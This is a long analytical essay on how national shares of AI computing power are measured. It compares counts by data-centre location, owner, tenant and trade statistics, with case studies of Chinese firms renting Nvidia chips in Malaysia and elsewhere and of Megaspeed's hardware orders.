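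About 60% of the 8.4-point gap between 5.8% and 14.2% comes from counting compute by access instead of ownership. Most of the rest comes from smuggled chips. This is a difference in coverage, since a Chinese company that bought a smuggled server possesses it just as it would a legal one. Dates explain very little of the gap because both counts use much the same sales data.

Without rented capacity, ChinaTalk's total is 1.8 million H100e, or 9%. That is close to Epoch's 10% by place, as expected if Chinese companies keep most of their own chips in China. Smuggling could easily explain the remaining percentage point, since Epoch's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e is higher than ChinaTalk's and would bring the total to 10%. But it isn't clear how many smuggled chips are in the import data. Chinese customs recorded some servers that Malaysia didn't, while chips that nobody declared would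 still be counted in the country that last recorded them.

The imports data also run six months longer. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that the US government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. If these were all H200s and all arrived, they would increase compute in China by half. But approved chips are not necessarily delivered, and Nvidia shipped no Hopper products, which include the H200, to China in the quarter to April 2026.

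The date of an estimate will matter more as the stock of chips grows. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is doubling every nine months, so two correct estimates half a year apart can differ considerably.

### How wrong the estimates could be

ChinaTalk's range of 1.8 to 4.8 million runs almost exactly from the sum of the four estimates' low ends to the sum of their high ends. The total would reach either limit only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If their errors were independent, combining the deviations as the square root of the sum of their squares would give a range of roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million, or 11% to 20% of the world total.

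Estimates of rented and smuggled chips may not be independent. A Chinese-linked company in Southeast Asia might rent out some of its chips and smuggle others, and an analyst who can't tell which is which could count the same chips in both.

ChinaTalk's second estimate, worked backwards from the compute needed to train and serve Chinese models, was also about 2.8 million. The two writers compared notes only after they had finished, so neither estimate was copied from the other. But both estimates are very uncertain, so such close agreement is partly luck.

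An official figure is lower. A speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, cited by a reader of ChinaTalk's article, reportedly put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. An H100 is rated at about one petaflop for 16-bit calculations and two for 8-bit ones, so the total could be 1.6 million or 0.8 million H100e. The higher number would be close to ChinaTalk's count of chips inside China.

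In November 2026, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* used a new model and lowered the estimated share of China's compute that is rented from over a third to about a fifth. It put the rented clusters suitable for training the most advanced models at roughly 1.2 million H100e, more than April's estimate for all rented compute. The rented pool could therefore be larger despite its smaller share, if China's total compute grew faster.

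But ChinaTalk finds that sites in Malaysia and Indonesia with likely Chinese tenants added 0.7 million H100e between January and October 2026. Subtracting those from 1.2 million leaves 0.5 million at the start of the year, below the bottom of ChinaTalk's April range. Some of the new capacity may not have been in use, and the 1.2 million leaves out smaller clusters. If these don't explain the gap, the April estimate was probably too high. With 0.5 million H100e of rented capacity, China's share by access would have been about 12% instead of 14%.

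China's share also depends on the unit used to count chips. Both ChinaTalk and Epoch's ownership data convert chips into H100e mainly by their 8-bit ratings. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as 224,000 H100e, but it thinks an H20 may beat an H100 at running finished models because of its memory. Counting each H20 as one H100 would raise the share of compute inside China from 9% to about 14%. This changes China's share about as much as adding all the rented capacity does, though it would be a fair measure of inference capacity only if other chips were adjusted in the same way.

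### Why the shares don't add up

Adding China's 10% share by place to its 14% share by access would obviously count chips twice, because most of the chips it can access are in China. Double counting is harder to spot when the figures seem to describe different companies.

The five largest American owners had 14.2 million H100e, or 71% of the 20 million sold, and the five developers used 6.1 million. Adding these figures gives 20.3 million, more than the total sold even before including Chinese companies or smaller clouds, because some chips are counted under both their owner and their user. OpenAI rents much of its compute from Microsoft and Oracle, and Anthropic rents from Amazon and Google. Google and Meta each appear as both an owner and, through their AI laboratories, a user.

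Adding the five American owners' 71% to the 14% that Chinese companies can access could count some chips twice. ChinaTalk's rental estimate includes a cluster in Malaysia that it links to Oracle and the Chinese company ByteDance, and chips that Oracle owns and ByteDance rents belong in both percentages. If all of China's rented capacity came from the five American companies, the combined share would be 80% rather than 85%, leaving 20% rather than 15% for everyone else.

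Smuggled chips can also be counted twice. Nvidia sold them to somebody, so they are already in the world total. An analyst who adds them to China's holdings has to subtract them from another owner's, most likely in the "Other" category.

### A register of sites, owners and tenants

One register could produce all three sets of national shares. Each row would describe a block of chips at one site, with one owner and one tenant. A building shared by two tenants would get two rows. Each chip would appear only once, so the world total would be the same whether the rows were grouped by country of site, owner or tenant.

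Each row would also need a range for the number of chips and for each link. To calculate a country's share by tenant, an analyst would use:

share = sum over rows of (chips × probability that the tenant's parent is in that country) ÷ total chips

Repeating the calculation with values drawn from the ranges, as Epoch already does for owners, would show how uncertain the result is.

Colossus 1, an xAI data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, is a useful test because its user changed. xAI, now part of SpaceX, originally ran its own work there. Epoch reported in May 2026 that Anthropic had agreed to rent the entire site, about 300,000 H100e, and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2.

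| | December 2025 | Under the lease |
|---|---|---|
| Site | United States | United States |
| Compute | 300,000 H100e | 300,000 H100e |
| Owner | xAI | SpaceX |
| Tenant or own user | xAI | Anthropic |

If nothing else had changed since December, this row alone would raise Anthropic's compute from 1.19 million to 1.49 million H100e and cut SpaceXAI's by almost half, to 315,000. National shares would stay the same because both companies are American. If the tenant had been Chinese, China's share by access would have risen by 1.5 percentage points, but its shares by place and owner wouldn't have changed.

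The ranges for Colossus 1 would be fairly narrow, because its location is certain and the lease covers the whole site. Its ownership is a little less clear, since Epoch says outside investors jointly own some of xAI's data centres.

Colossus 2 would be hard to record in the register because Epoch says only that Anthropic will rent part of it. xAI is aiming for about 1.4 million H100e there. If Anthropic rented between 10% and 40% of that, it would get 140,000 to 560,000 H100e, a range wider than the entire capacity of Colossus 1. The reported rent of up to $15 billion a year doesn't settle Anthropic's share because it covers both sites.

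Two rows of the register, for the large campuses Colossus 1 and Project Rainier, would still cover more than half of the 1.49 million H100e. Project Rainier, Amazon's campus in Indiana, had about 500,000 H100e for Anthropic at the end of 2025.

Filling in the rest would be much slower. Epoch's list of large data centres covers less than half of the world's AI compute, and many cloud buildings have too many tenants for outsiders to identify. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves companies headquartered in China, and none would say. The register would therefore need a large "unknown tenant" category, at least until cloud companies report more about their customers.

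## Cloud capacity counted by region and by seller

Cloud companies keep the number of chips at each site secret, but they have to tell customers which chips they can rent and where. The OECD uses these public listings to count AI compute by country.

*Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues, 2025) counts cloud regions, which are groups of linked data centres that a provider names after a nearby city. A customer chooses a region when renting a machine. The researchers list the regions of nine large providers, check each provider's website and customer interface for the AI chips on offer there, and add up the regions by country. According to the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, the nine providers account for over 70% of world spending on public cloud services, which anyone can rent on demand.

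### Two censuses and an update

The pilot took place in October 2023 and covered six providers, three American and three Chinese. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), report the results. They looked for five Nvidia models, including the V100 from 2017, the A100 from 2020 and the H100. These are some of their counts:

| Country | All regions | With any of the five | With A100 | With H100 |
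|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 36 | 27 | 9 | 0 |
| United States | 27 | 22 | 18 | 8 |
| Japan | 9 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Singapore | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Netherlands | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Finland | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| World | 187 | 101 | 48 | 9 |

(The OECD's summary also gives 101 as the number of regions in its member countries, with or without AI chips. Both figures are right, and the match is a coincidence.)

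China had the most cloud regions with AI chips, but most of them offered the V100, which may be too slow for training large models. Besides the United States and China, 15 countries offered the A100 or H100, and the researchers call them the "Compute North". Another 13, the "Compute South", had only V100s, which can still run trained models. The remaining countries are the "Compute Desert".

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) extended the census to all nine providers. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* gives the totals as 225 regions, of which 132 offered AI chips, in 33 countries. The United States had 26 of the 132, China 22 and the European Union 27.

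The two censuses don't reliably show a trend. China's count of regions fell by almost a fifth between them, but China surely didn't lose that share of its AI compute. The number of South American countries counted as having AI chips also fell, from four to one (Brazil). Providers may have retired their V100s, or the researchers may have changed which chips they counted. In either case, the count of regions can fall while the stock of chips grows quickly.

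The OECD has since automated the work. Its programs query the providers' systems and count availability zones, the smaller units that make up a region. The OECD covers seven providers: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Exoscale, a small European company. It plans to add others, including Huawei, Oracle and CoreWeave. It sorts each zone into one of four tiers by the best chip offered there, or into a fifth category if the zone offers none.

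Tier 1, for chips that can train models, includes both the A100 and the B300, which is several generations newer. Google's TPU v3 appears in both tier 1 and tier 2. For each tier, the OECD divides the number of a country's zones in that tier by the country's total number of zones. A country whose only zone offers a tier 1 chip therefore scores 100%, while a country with 30 such zones out of 60 scores 50%. The shares show the mix of equipment within a country, but not which country has more of it.

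### Regions of unequal size

The United States has 20% of the 132 regions with AI chips, slightly less than the European Union's share, but it has 72% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's import data. China has 17% of the regions and about 10% of the compute. Differences in dates and coverage can't account for a gap as large as the American one. The regional count gives a region with a few hundred chips the same weight as one with 100,000.

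Lehdonvirta and colleagues tried to fill this gap by interviewing ten experts, three of them from large cloud companies. None would or could give numbers. They generally agreed that American regions had more chips of any given model than regions elsewhere, and some said a region might have so few that only a limited number of customers could use them. The researchers concluded that adding quantities would probably strengthen the patterns they found. This is plausible for the American lead in advanced chips, but if American sites were much larger, adding quantities would also have put the United States ahead of China, which leads in the number of regions.

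*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operate 18% of the projects, but these account for 48% of the total value, the paper's proxy for computing capacity. Chinese companies operate 8% of the projects, which account for 5% of the value.

The American share would rise to 84% if American companies ran all the projects with no identified operator, which are worth 36% of the total. The dataset also isn't a random sample. The researchers began by asking a search tool about each country's "sovereign compute projects", so they were more likely to find projects with political backing than ordinary commercial ones.

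### Private clusters and rented machines

The OECD's method also leaves out machines that companies or governments keep for their own use. The pilot puts Finland in the Compute Desert because its one cloud region offered none of the five chips. Finland also has LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 AMD graphics processors. Its public ownership and its AMD chips each excluded it from the census.

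Smaller commercial clouds are missing too. Saari and Wu examined 19 alternatives to the large American providers that sell or plan to sell AI computing in Europe, and found that eight have capacity in Finland (*Chasing the AI Cloud in Europe*, 2026). They cite an estimate that there are just over 100 "neoclouds" worldwide, which are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The OECD's nine providers may receive 70% of all cloud spending, but that includes web hosting and storage, so their share of AI computing could be quite different.

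The census records that a region offers the H100, but a customer who tries to rent a thousand of them there may find that other tenants have already rented them all. Vacancy rates are available for the buildings, and Saari and Wu report that less than 10% of the space in Europe's main data-centre markets was empty in 2025. These rates don't show how many chips are available, because empty space has no chips in it and some chips in occupied space may be idle.

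A region's location also doesn't show who rents its capacity. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* describes start-ups in Kenya whose staff work at night because renting overseas capacity is cheaper then. Kenya has no regions in the census, so the capacity these companies rent is counted in whichever country hosts the machines.

### Japan at three levels of compute sovereignty

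Governments often say they want "compute sovereignty", meaning some form of national control over AI computing. Hawkins and colleagues divide the idea into three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the vendors that supply the chips.

The 132 cloud regions with AI chips are spread across 33 countries, but their ownership is much more concentrated. American companies run 87, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder. Only 26 of the regions are in the United States, so at least 61 of the American companies' regions are abroad. ITPro quotes the study's conclusion that only the United States, China and "a handful of European countries" have data centres run by their own cloud companies. Most regions depend on Nvidia chips, although American and Chinese cloud companies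 are investing in chips of their own.

Japan ranks high on territory and low on company nationality. In the pilot, the three levels look like this:

| Level | Measure | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Regions offering the A100 | 3, behind only the United States and China |
| Company | Regions run by Japanese providers | 0 |
| Chip vendor | Nationality of the vendor | American |

The choice of providers and chips determined the last two rows before anyone checked a website. All six providers in the pilot are American or Chinese, and all five chips are Nvidia's. The three providers added in 2025 are European, so the census still had no Japanese provider. Yet *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists both domestic and global companies with cloud regions in Japan, and names two Korean providers, KT Cloud and NHN Cloud, in South Korea. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge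 that local companies outside the census may contribute meaningfully to their home markets. Japan's zero therefore means that none of the biggest cloud companies is Japanese, while the country's domestic capacity remains unknown.

The phrase "companies that own the data centres" is also imprecise, because cloud companies often lease their buildings. Saari and Wu report that cloud companies contract 70–75% of the capacity built by colocation companies, which rent out data-centre space. If an American cloud company rents a hall in Tokyo from NTT, a Japanese colocation company, the census classifies the region as American even though the building's owner is Japanese. This makes sense if the question is who can close a customer's account, but a more accurate label would be "nationality of the cloud provider".

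A cloud provider's nationality matters legally because the provider has to obey its home country's laws as well as those of the country where its data centre is located. Lehdonvirta and colleagues cite the US CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets American law enforcement demand data that American companies hold in any country. Richardson and colleagues therefore criticise studies that treat the location of a data centre as evidence of control over it, though they add that a legal claim doesn't guarantee control either.

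A country may reasonably choose to rely on foreign providers, however. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* criticises Australia for confusing data centres on its soil with sovereignty, but also argues that meeting all of the country's demand for running AI models from domestically owned centres would be inefficient and probably infeasible. For a government that mainly wants fast service and local jobs, counting capacity by location is more useful than counting it by the provider's nationality.

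### German computing with an Irish invoice

In statistics on trade in services, a country records an export when a company resident there sells a service to a customer resident elsewhere, regardless of where the machines are. A subsidiary is normally resident where it is established, even if its parent is foreign.

Suppose an American cloud company sells to all its European customers through an Irish subsidiary. A German subsidiary owns and runs the group's data centre in Frankfurt. A carmaker in Munich pays the Irish company $100 million for a year's computing in Frankfurt. The Irish company pays the German subsidiary $40 million for running the machines and the American parent $45 million for the software, and keeps the other $15 million as profit.

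The customer and all the chips are in Germany, but German statistics show a $100 million import of computer services from Ireland and a $40 million export to Ireland. No record shows the United States selling cloud capacity to Germany.

The amounts also depend on what the group's companies charge each other, known as transfer prices. Tax rules generally require them to charge roughly what independent companies would. But nobody else sells the parent's software, so there is no market price to compare, and the group may be able to defend a wide range. This is what happens if it sets the software fee at $20 million instead:

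| Record, in millions of dollars | Fee of $45 million | Fee of $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland's exports to Germany | 100 | 100 |
| Germany's exports to Ireland | 40 | 40 |
| US exports to Ireland | 45 | 20 |
| US exports to Germany | 0 | 0 |
| Profit in Ireland | 15 | 40 |

American exports fall by more than half, although the carmaker runs the same programs on the same chips. Statisticians may also classify the fee as a payment for intellectual property rather than for cloud services. If the carmaker signed its contract with the American parent instead, the United States would record $100 million of exports to Germany, again with no change in Frankfurt.

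The buyer's address can mislead in the same way. If the carmaker orders its computing through a purchasing company in the Netherlands, Ireland records an export to the Netherlands. If the carmaker moves its work from Frankfurt to Virginia under the same contract, the sale is still recorded as an Irish export to Germany. Some platforms move calls to AI models between regions automatically.

### Cloud revenue and the location of data centres

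It is very hard to infer where a cloud company's machines are from its accounts. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) cite estimates that about half of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States, but note that cloud companies don't publish how their own capacity is distributed across countries. They say that even with this information, it would be unclear how capacity translates into the revenue and profit that subsidiaries report, or how much transfer prices affect those figures.

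In their data on the United States, Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about $350 billion of cloud revenue over four quarters. American exports of computer services, which include cloud services, ran at an annual rate of $82 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Dividing the exports by the revenue gives 23%, but this is neither the share of cloud revenue that comes from foreign customers nor the share of machines abroad.

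The $350 billion includes sales by subsidiaries such as the Irish one, which are not American exports. The $82 billion includes other companies' exports and services unrelated to cloud computing, and it may include fees between parts of the same group. More detailed export data would help separate the three companies' cloud revenue from the rest of the $82 billion, but it would still leave out the subsidiaries' sales.

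The World Bank reports an estimate that the United States accounts for 87% of global cloud computing exports. This share reflects American companies' dominance of cross-border sales. It would be a very inaccurate guide to where the machines are, since the United States has only about half of the world's data-centre capacity.

Revenue is also a poor measure of the amount of computing. Carpinelli and colleagues think conventional services probably still bring in most of the big cloud companies' cloud revenue, and the companies don't report AI revenue separately. Prices also vary widely between sellers: Saari and Wu cite average on-demand prices of $98 an hour for a machine with eight H100s from a large cloud company and $34 for a roughly equivalent one from a neocloud. At those prices, $100 million rents about 930 H100s for a year from the large cloud company and about 2,700 from the neocloud.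 Large customers negotiate confidential discounts, which make the conversion even less certain.

### Reporting by site, customer and corporate group

The most direct correction would be for cloud companies to report their capacity at each site. Power is probably the easiest quantity to start with, because the grid connection limits it and the electricity company measures it. But megawatts convert only roughly into chips:

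number of H100s = (site's power ÷ overhead ratio ÷ power per server) × 8

The overhead ratio is the site's total power divided by the power that reaches the computers. Most of the rest goes to cooling. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) gives 10.2 kilowatts as the peak draw of a server with eight H100s, and ratios from 1.2 for a large new site to 1.8 for an ordinary company's data centre in a hot climate. A 100-megawatt site full of these servers would have between 44,000 and 65,000 H100s. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so at the average implied by Epoch AI's world totals, the same 100 megawatts would support about 150,000 H100e.

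The calculation also assumes that the site contains only AI servers. Saari and Wu put London's data-centre market at 1.3 gigawatts and Frankfurt's at 1.2, but these figures include conventional computing, so neither can be used directly in the formula. A report of capacity would need to give chip models and quantities as well as megawatts. Confidentiality would be an obstacle, as it is for a detailed table of Nvidia's sales, and delaying publication would help in both cases. Norway already requires data-centre operators to register and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads, according to Lehdonvirta and colleagues.

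Site reports wouldn't identify the customers, but cloud companies could break down their sales by the country of each customer's ultimate parent. The carmaker's purchases would then count as German even if a Dutch subsidiary paid the bill. Cloud companies would have to trace corporate ownership, but they already know which company signed each contract. As in Nvidia's accounts, the figures would still cover only direct customers.

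Statistical offices could publish trade between companies in the same group separately from trade with outsiders, as the United States already does for some of its services trade. In the Frankfurt example, this would separate out the payments of $40 million and $45 million, whose sizes the group largely chose itself. That would leave one $100 million sale by an American group's Irish subsidiary to a German carmaker, and the site report would show that the chips were in Frankfurt.

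## Clusters in Southeast Asia rented by Chinese companies

A site report would count the chips in a Malaysian data centre as Malaysian capacity even if a company in Beijing rented all of them. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that compute rented in data centres abroad would make up 24% of China's computing capacity by the end of the year, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. About three-quarters of that rented capacity is in Southeast Asia, so the region would have roughly 18% of China's total.

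### ByteDance's cluster in Malaysia

On 12 March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, was arranging to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* describes the plan as 500 racks of 72 chips each, worth around $2.5 billion. Aolani Cloud would own and operate the racks, which Aivres, a Californian server builder, would supply. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Straits Times' *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*.

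A B200 of this type has about 2.5 times the rated performance of an H100, so the cluster would come to 90,000 H100e, or a little under half a percent of the compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025. It would count toward these countries:

| Statistic | Country |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's revenue, by direct customer's headquarters | United States, or China if Nvidia goes by Aivres's parent |
| Malaysia's imports, by country of origin | Depends on where Aivres has the racks built |
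| Installed chips, by site | Malaysia |
| OECD's census of cloud regions | None, because it doesn't cover Aolani |
| Installed chips, by registered owner | Probably Malaysia |
| Installed chips, by owner's holding company | Cayman Islands |
| Installed chips, by owner's main office | Probably Singapore |
| Installed chips, by tenant's ultimate parent | China |
| Installed chips, by end user | Many countries, mostly outside China |

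Going by the owner alone, Aolani's chips could be assigned to any of three countries. A group of investors including K3 Ventures, a Singapore venture-capital firm, set up Aolani in late 2023 with a holding company in the Cayman Islands, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*.

The 36,000 chips planned for ByteDance's cluster don't quite fit a later announcement by Aolani. In September 2026 Aolani said it would install 22,000 Blackwell Ultra chips in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027, bringing its total to over 48,000 (LiveNews.co.nz's *Aolani Collaborates With NVIDIA to Expand AI Factory Infrastructure Across Southeast Asia* carries the press release). That leaves about 26,000 chips for everything else Aolani has, fewer than the cluster was supposed to contain. Aolani may have scaled the cluster down, or some of the 22,000 may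 belong to it. Adding the two announcements together would give 58,000 chips, about 10,000 more than Aolani's stated total.

### Who controls the cluster

Malaysia's government, the building's owner and Aolani could each stop the cluster from operating. The government might do so through instructions to data-centre operators. In November 2026, the trade ministry had the country's investment agency tell operators not to provide space or services to seven companies blacklisted by the United States, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026).

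ByteDance's only legal power to keep Aolani's machines running comes from its contract, but it is a very important customer. Aolani had about $100 million of hardware in March, and this cluster would cost 25 times as much. Tom's Hardware notes that it isn't clear who is paying for the expansion.

Spring, a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance, accounted for 73% of the British cloud company Nscale's revenue in 2025, according to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026). An operator this dependent on one tenant could still cut it off, but the operator might go bankrupt soon afterwards.

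ByteDance would decide what the chips are used for. The Decoder reports that the company plans to use them for research outside China and for its growing number of AI customers abroad, and that it has large AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle. A ByteDance employee in California might therefore start a training run in Malaysia.

ByteDance would presumably also keep the trained model. Aolani says that its customers do not own or have any claim over the chips, but this doesn't cover the files the chips produce. If Aolani shut down the cluster, ByteDance would still have any copies of the model it had already made, but a chatbot running there would be interrupted until ByteDance found other machines.

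Nvidia has the most control before it delivers its products. It told Tom's Hardware that its finance, compliance and field operations teams must clear all cloud partners before they can receive any. It also defended the arrangement, saying the export rules allow clouds outside controlled countries "by design".

### Eighty terabytes in four suitcases

A 2025 Wall Street Journal report, which appeared in the Indian newspaper Mint, shows why an analyst without access to contracts could miss a large training job when using internet traffic between Malaysian data centres and China to identify Chinese tenants.

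In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video for training an AI model. Their employer, an unnamed Chinese AI developer, had rented about 300 servers there with advanced Nvidia chips. The engineers fed the data into the servers and later returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it produces.

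If the servers had eight chips each, they had 2,400 chips in total. Running them for two months would use about 3.5 million chip-hours and send hardly any traffic to China.

Internet traffic would be a poor measure of how much the engineers used the chips, even if they had sent everything online. At one gigabit per second, sending 80 terabytes takes about a week and sending 300 gigabytes of results takes 40 minutes, whether the chips run for three days or three months. The company's connection was probably slower, since it expected the transfer to take months, but the amount of data would be the same.

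Traffic may be more useful for detecting chips that serve a chatbot, because users have to send requests and receive answers. But it would show where the users are, and text uses so little bandwidth that a data centre streaming films could easily have more traffic than one running a popular chatbot.

A tenant's registered address can be a poor guide to where demand comes from. The same developer first rented from this data centre in July 2024 through a subsidiary in Singapore. After Nvidia and its vendors began checking end users more strictly, the data centre asked the developer to use a Malaysian company instead. The developer registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. A register of tenants by place of incorporation would have shown the demand moving from Singapore to Malaysia, although the engineers still came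 from Beijing.

A tenant can also change without any chips moving, which leaves customs offices with nothing to record. In early 2025 a Beijing technology company took over a lease on 200 AI servers that a Malaysian data centre had intended for an American cloud company.

### Other leases

Tencent, the Chinese internet company, has the largest lease in these reports. The Financial Times reported in September 2026 that Tencent had agreed to rent about 100,000 advanced AI chips from Oracle for five years, at several data centres in Southeast Asia. The deal is worth about $7 billion, with roughly 30% paid upfront. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Straits Times' *China's Tencent leases 100,000 chips from US tech firm Oracle* (2026).

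Neither company has said which chips these are or which countries they are in. The price gives a clue:

$7 billion ÷ (100,000 chips × 5 years × 8,760 hours a year) ≈ $1.60 per chip per hour

Tom's Hardware's *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* compares this price with the roughly $2.80 an hour for an H100 on a one-year contract, and suggests that it fits older Hopper chips better than Blackwell ones. The lease covers 100,000 H100e if the chips are H100s or H200s, and about 250,000 if they are B200s. That is between a tenth and a quarter of ChinaTalk's April estimate for all the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. A table of compute by owner would list it as American.

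Other reported leases and plans have different combinations of countries:

| Tenant | Operator | Site | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Datasection (Japan) | Japan and Australia | Over $1.2 billion of Blackwell rentals |
| ByteDance | Nscale (UK) | Norway | Over 2,000 B200s |
| ByteDance | Not reported | Indonesia | Over 7,000 B200s, under consideration |
| Moonshot AI | Not yet agreed | Europe | Clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips, in talks |

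Readers may be able to identify these tenants from company filings only if they already know the names of the tenants' subsidiaries. According to Morales, Nscale did not mention ByteDance directly in its filings for a US stock listing, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer. Anyone who classified Nscale's customers from these documents alone would probably have attributed most of its revenue to Singapore.

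Chinese companies' reliance on rented chips also varies with the type of work. Jacobs's *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* relays a Financial Times report that both companies train some of their newest models in Southeast Asia, while Chinese companies increasingly run finished models on domestic chips. Moonshot's talks in Europe are an exception, because the company wants those clusters for inference, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. If the usual pattern holds, the Institute for Progress's 24% figure understates how much Chinese companies rely on rented chips for training and overstates how much they rely on them for running chatbots.

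### What has happened to the leases since November 2026

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 gives operators already serving Chinese-owned companies 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Until then, it is uncertain whether Chinese companies will be able to keep using the chips they have leased.

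Lenders reacted within days. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 25 November that four loans totalling $7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders. The loans were for projects serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Bloomberg did not report any cancelled deals.

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that all Chinese companies would have less advanced compute, whenever they began leasing abroad. He said the rule would probably affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models. Alibaba said the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad (CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*).

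Tencent is considering moving up to half of its 2027 budget for buying and renting Nvidia chips and related hardware to Chinese suppliers, and Alibaba and ByteDance are also shifting spending to them. None has settled on an amount because they don't yet know how strictly the United States will enforce the rule, according to Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives*. China's chip production is struggling to keep up with demand, so money moved out of Malaysia may not buy the same amount of compute in China.

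Some tenants might even move to the United States. Analysts in The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* point out that Chinese companies can still lease data centres there. If Tencent moved its work from Oracle's machines in Singapore to Oracle's in Texas, China's share of compute by access would stay the same, but the figures for Southeast Asia would no longer include Tencent's use of foreign chips.

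### Megaspeed's hardware

Aolani and Oracle rent to Chinese companies. Oracle is clearly not Chinese, but the nationality of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company at the centre of Culper's report, is much harder to determine.

Megaspeed started in 2015 as a Chinese video-game developer called 7Road International, according to Business Today's *Alibaba funding, Singapore base, $4 billion Nvidia chips*, and later turned to cloud computing. C4ADS cites reports by Bloomberg and the New York Times that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, more than any other company in Southeast Asia. Culper gives the same figure for a Malaysian subsidiary, but for December 2024 to January 2026. Both figures can be right only if nearly all the hardware arrived in that shorter period and through that subsidiary.

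Most of it came from Aivres. Reuters has since reviewed internal records of 110 contracts and other transactions that Megaspeed approved in 2024 and 2025. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the largest orders that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's main Malaysian subsidiary, placed with Aivres:

| Order | Price | Price per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 249 GB300 computing modules | $804 million | $3.2 million |
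| Additional components for those modules | $136 million | |
| 2,362 servers with H100s | $578 million | $245,000 |
| 1,088 servers with H100s | $265 million | $244,000 |
| 2,248 servers with H200s | $547 million | $243,000 |
| 818 servers with H200s | $199 million | $243,000 |

The orders total about $2.5 billion, equal to 55% of the reported imports. Reuters could not establish which orders Aivres fulfilled, so they cannot be treated as a second record of the same imports.

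The records total $13.3 billion, nearly three times the value of the imports, but Reuters cautions that this sum includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions. Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, appears repeatedly as a customer. Reuters groups a $445 million agreement for 2,248 computing modules with Apex's deals. One of the orders to Aivres was for the same number of H200 servers, which suggests that the two transactions overlap.

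Another entry in the same group is a $1.1 billion agreement for 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity. Suppose each of the 249 GB300 modules is a rack of 72 chips, and each chip is rated at 2.5 petaflops:

249 racks × 72 chips × 2.5 petaflops = 44,820 petaflops

The match is exact, so Speedmatrix almost certainly ordered those racks to supply this agreement. The purchases and customer agreements for these two batches total about $3.0 billion in the records, but the hardware cost about $1.5 billion. Converting the full $13.3 billion into chips would count these machines at least twice.

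AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) reports that the documents do not name the end users or show any hardware reaching China. The documents are evidence of how much compute Megaspeed planned to rent out and to whom, but they do not establish whether it diverted other chips.

### Megaspeed's shareholders and its creditor

Nvidia has said that Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders. Company filings are consistent with this for Megaspeed's direct owner, Swiftdata, which is another Singapore company. The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026) describes a visit to Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026, where reporters found what seemed to be an interior design firm. The firm's co-founder denied knowing Swiftdata or Megaspeed. C4ADS describes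 a complex network of ultimate beneficial owners, the people who ultimately benefit from the shares, and thinks they may have ties to China. Nvidia's statement could therefore be correct about Megaspeed's direct shareholder even if the owners further up the chain are Chinese.

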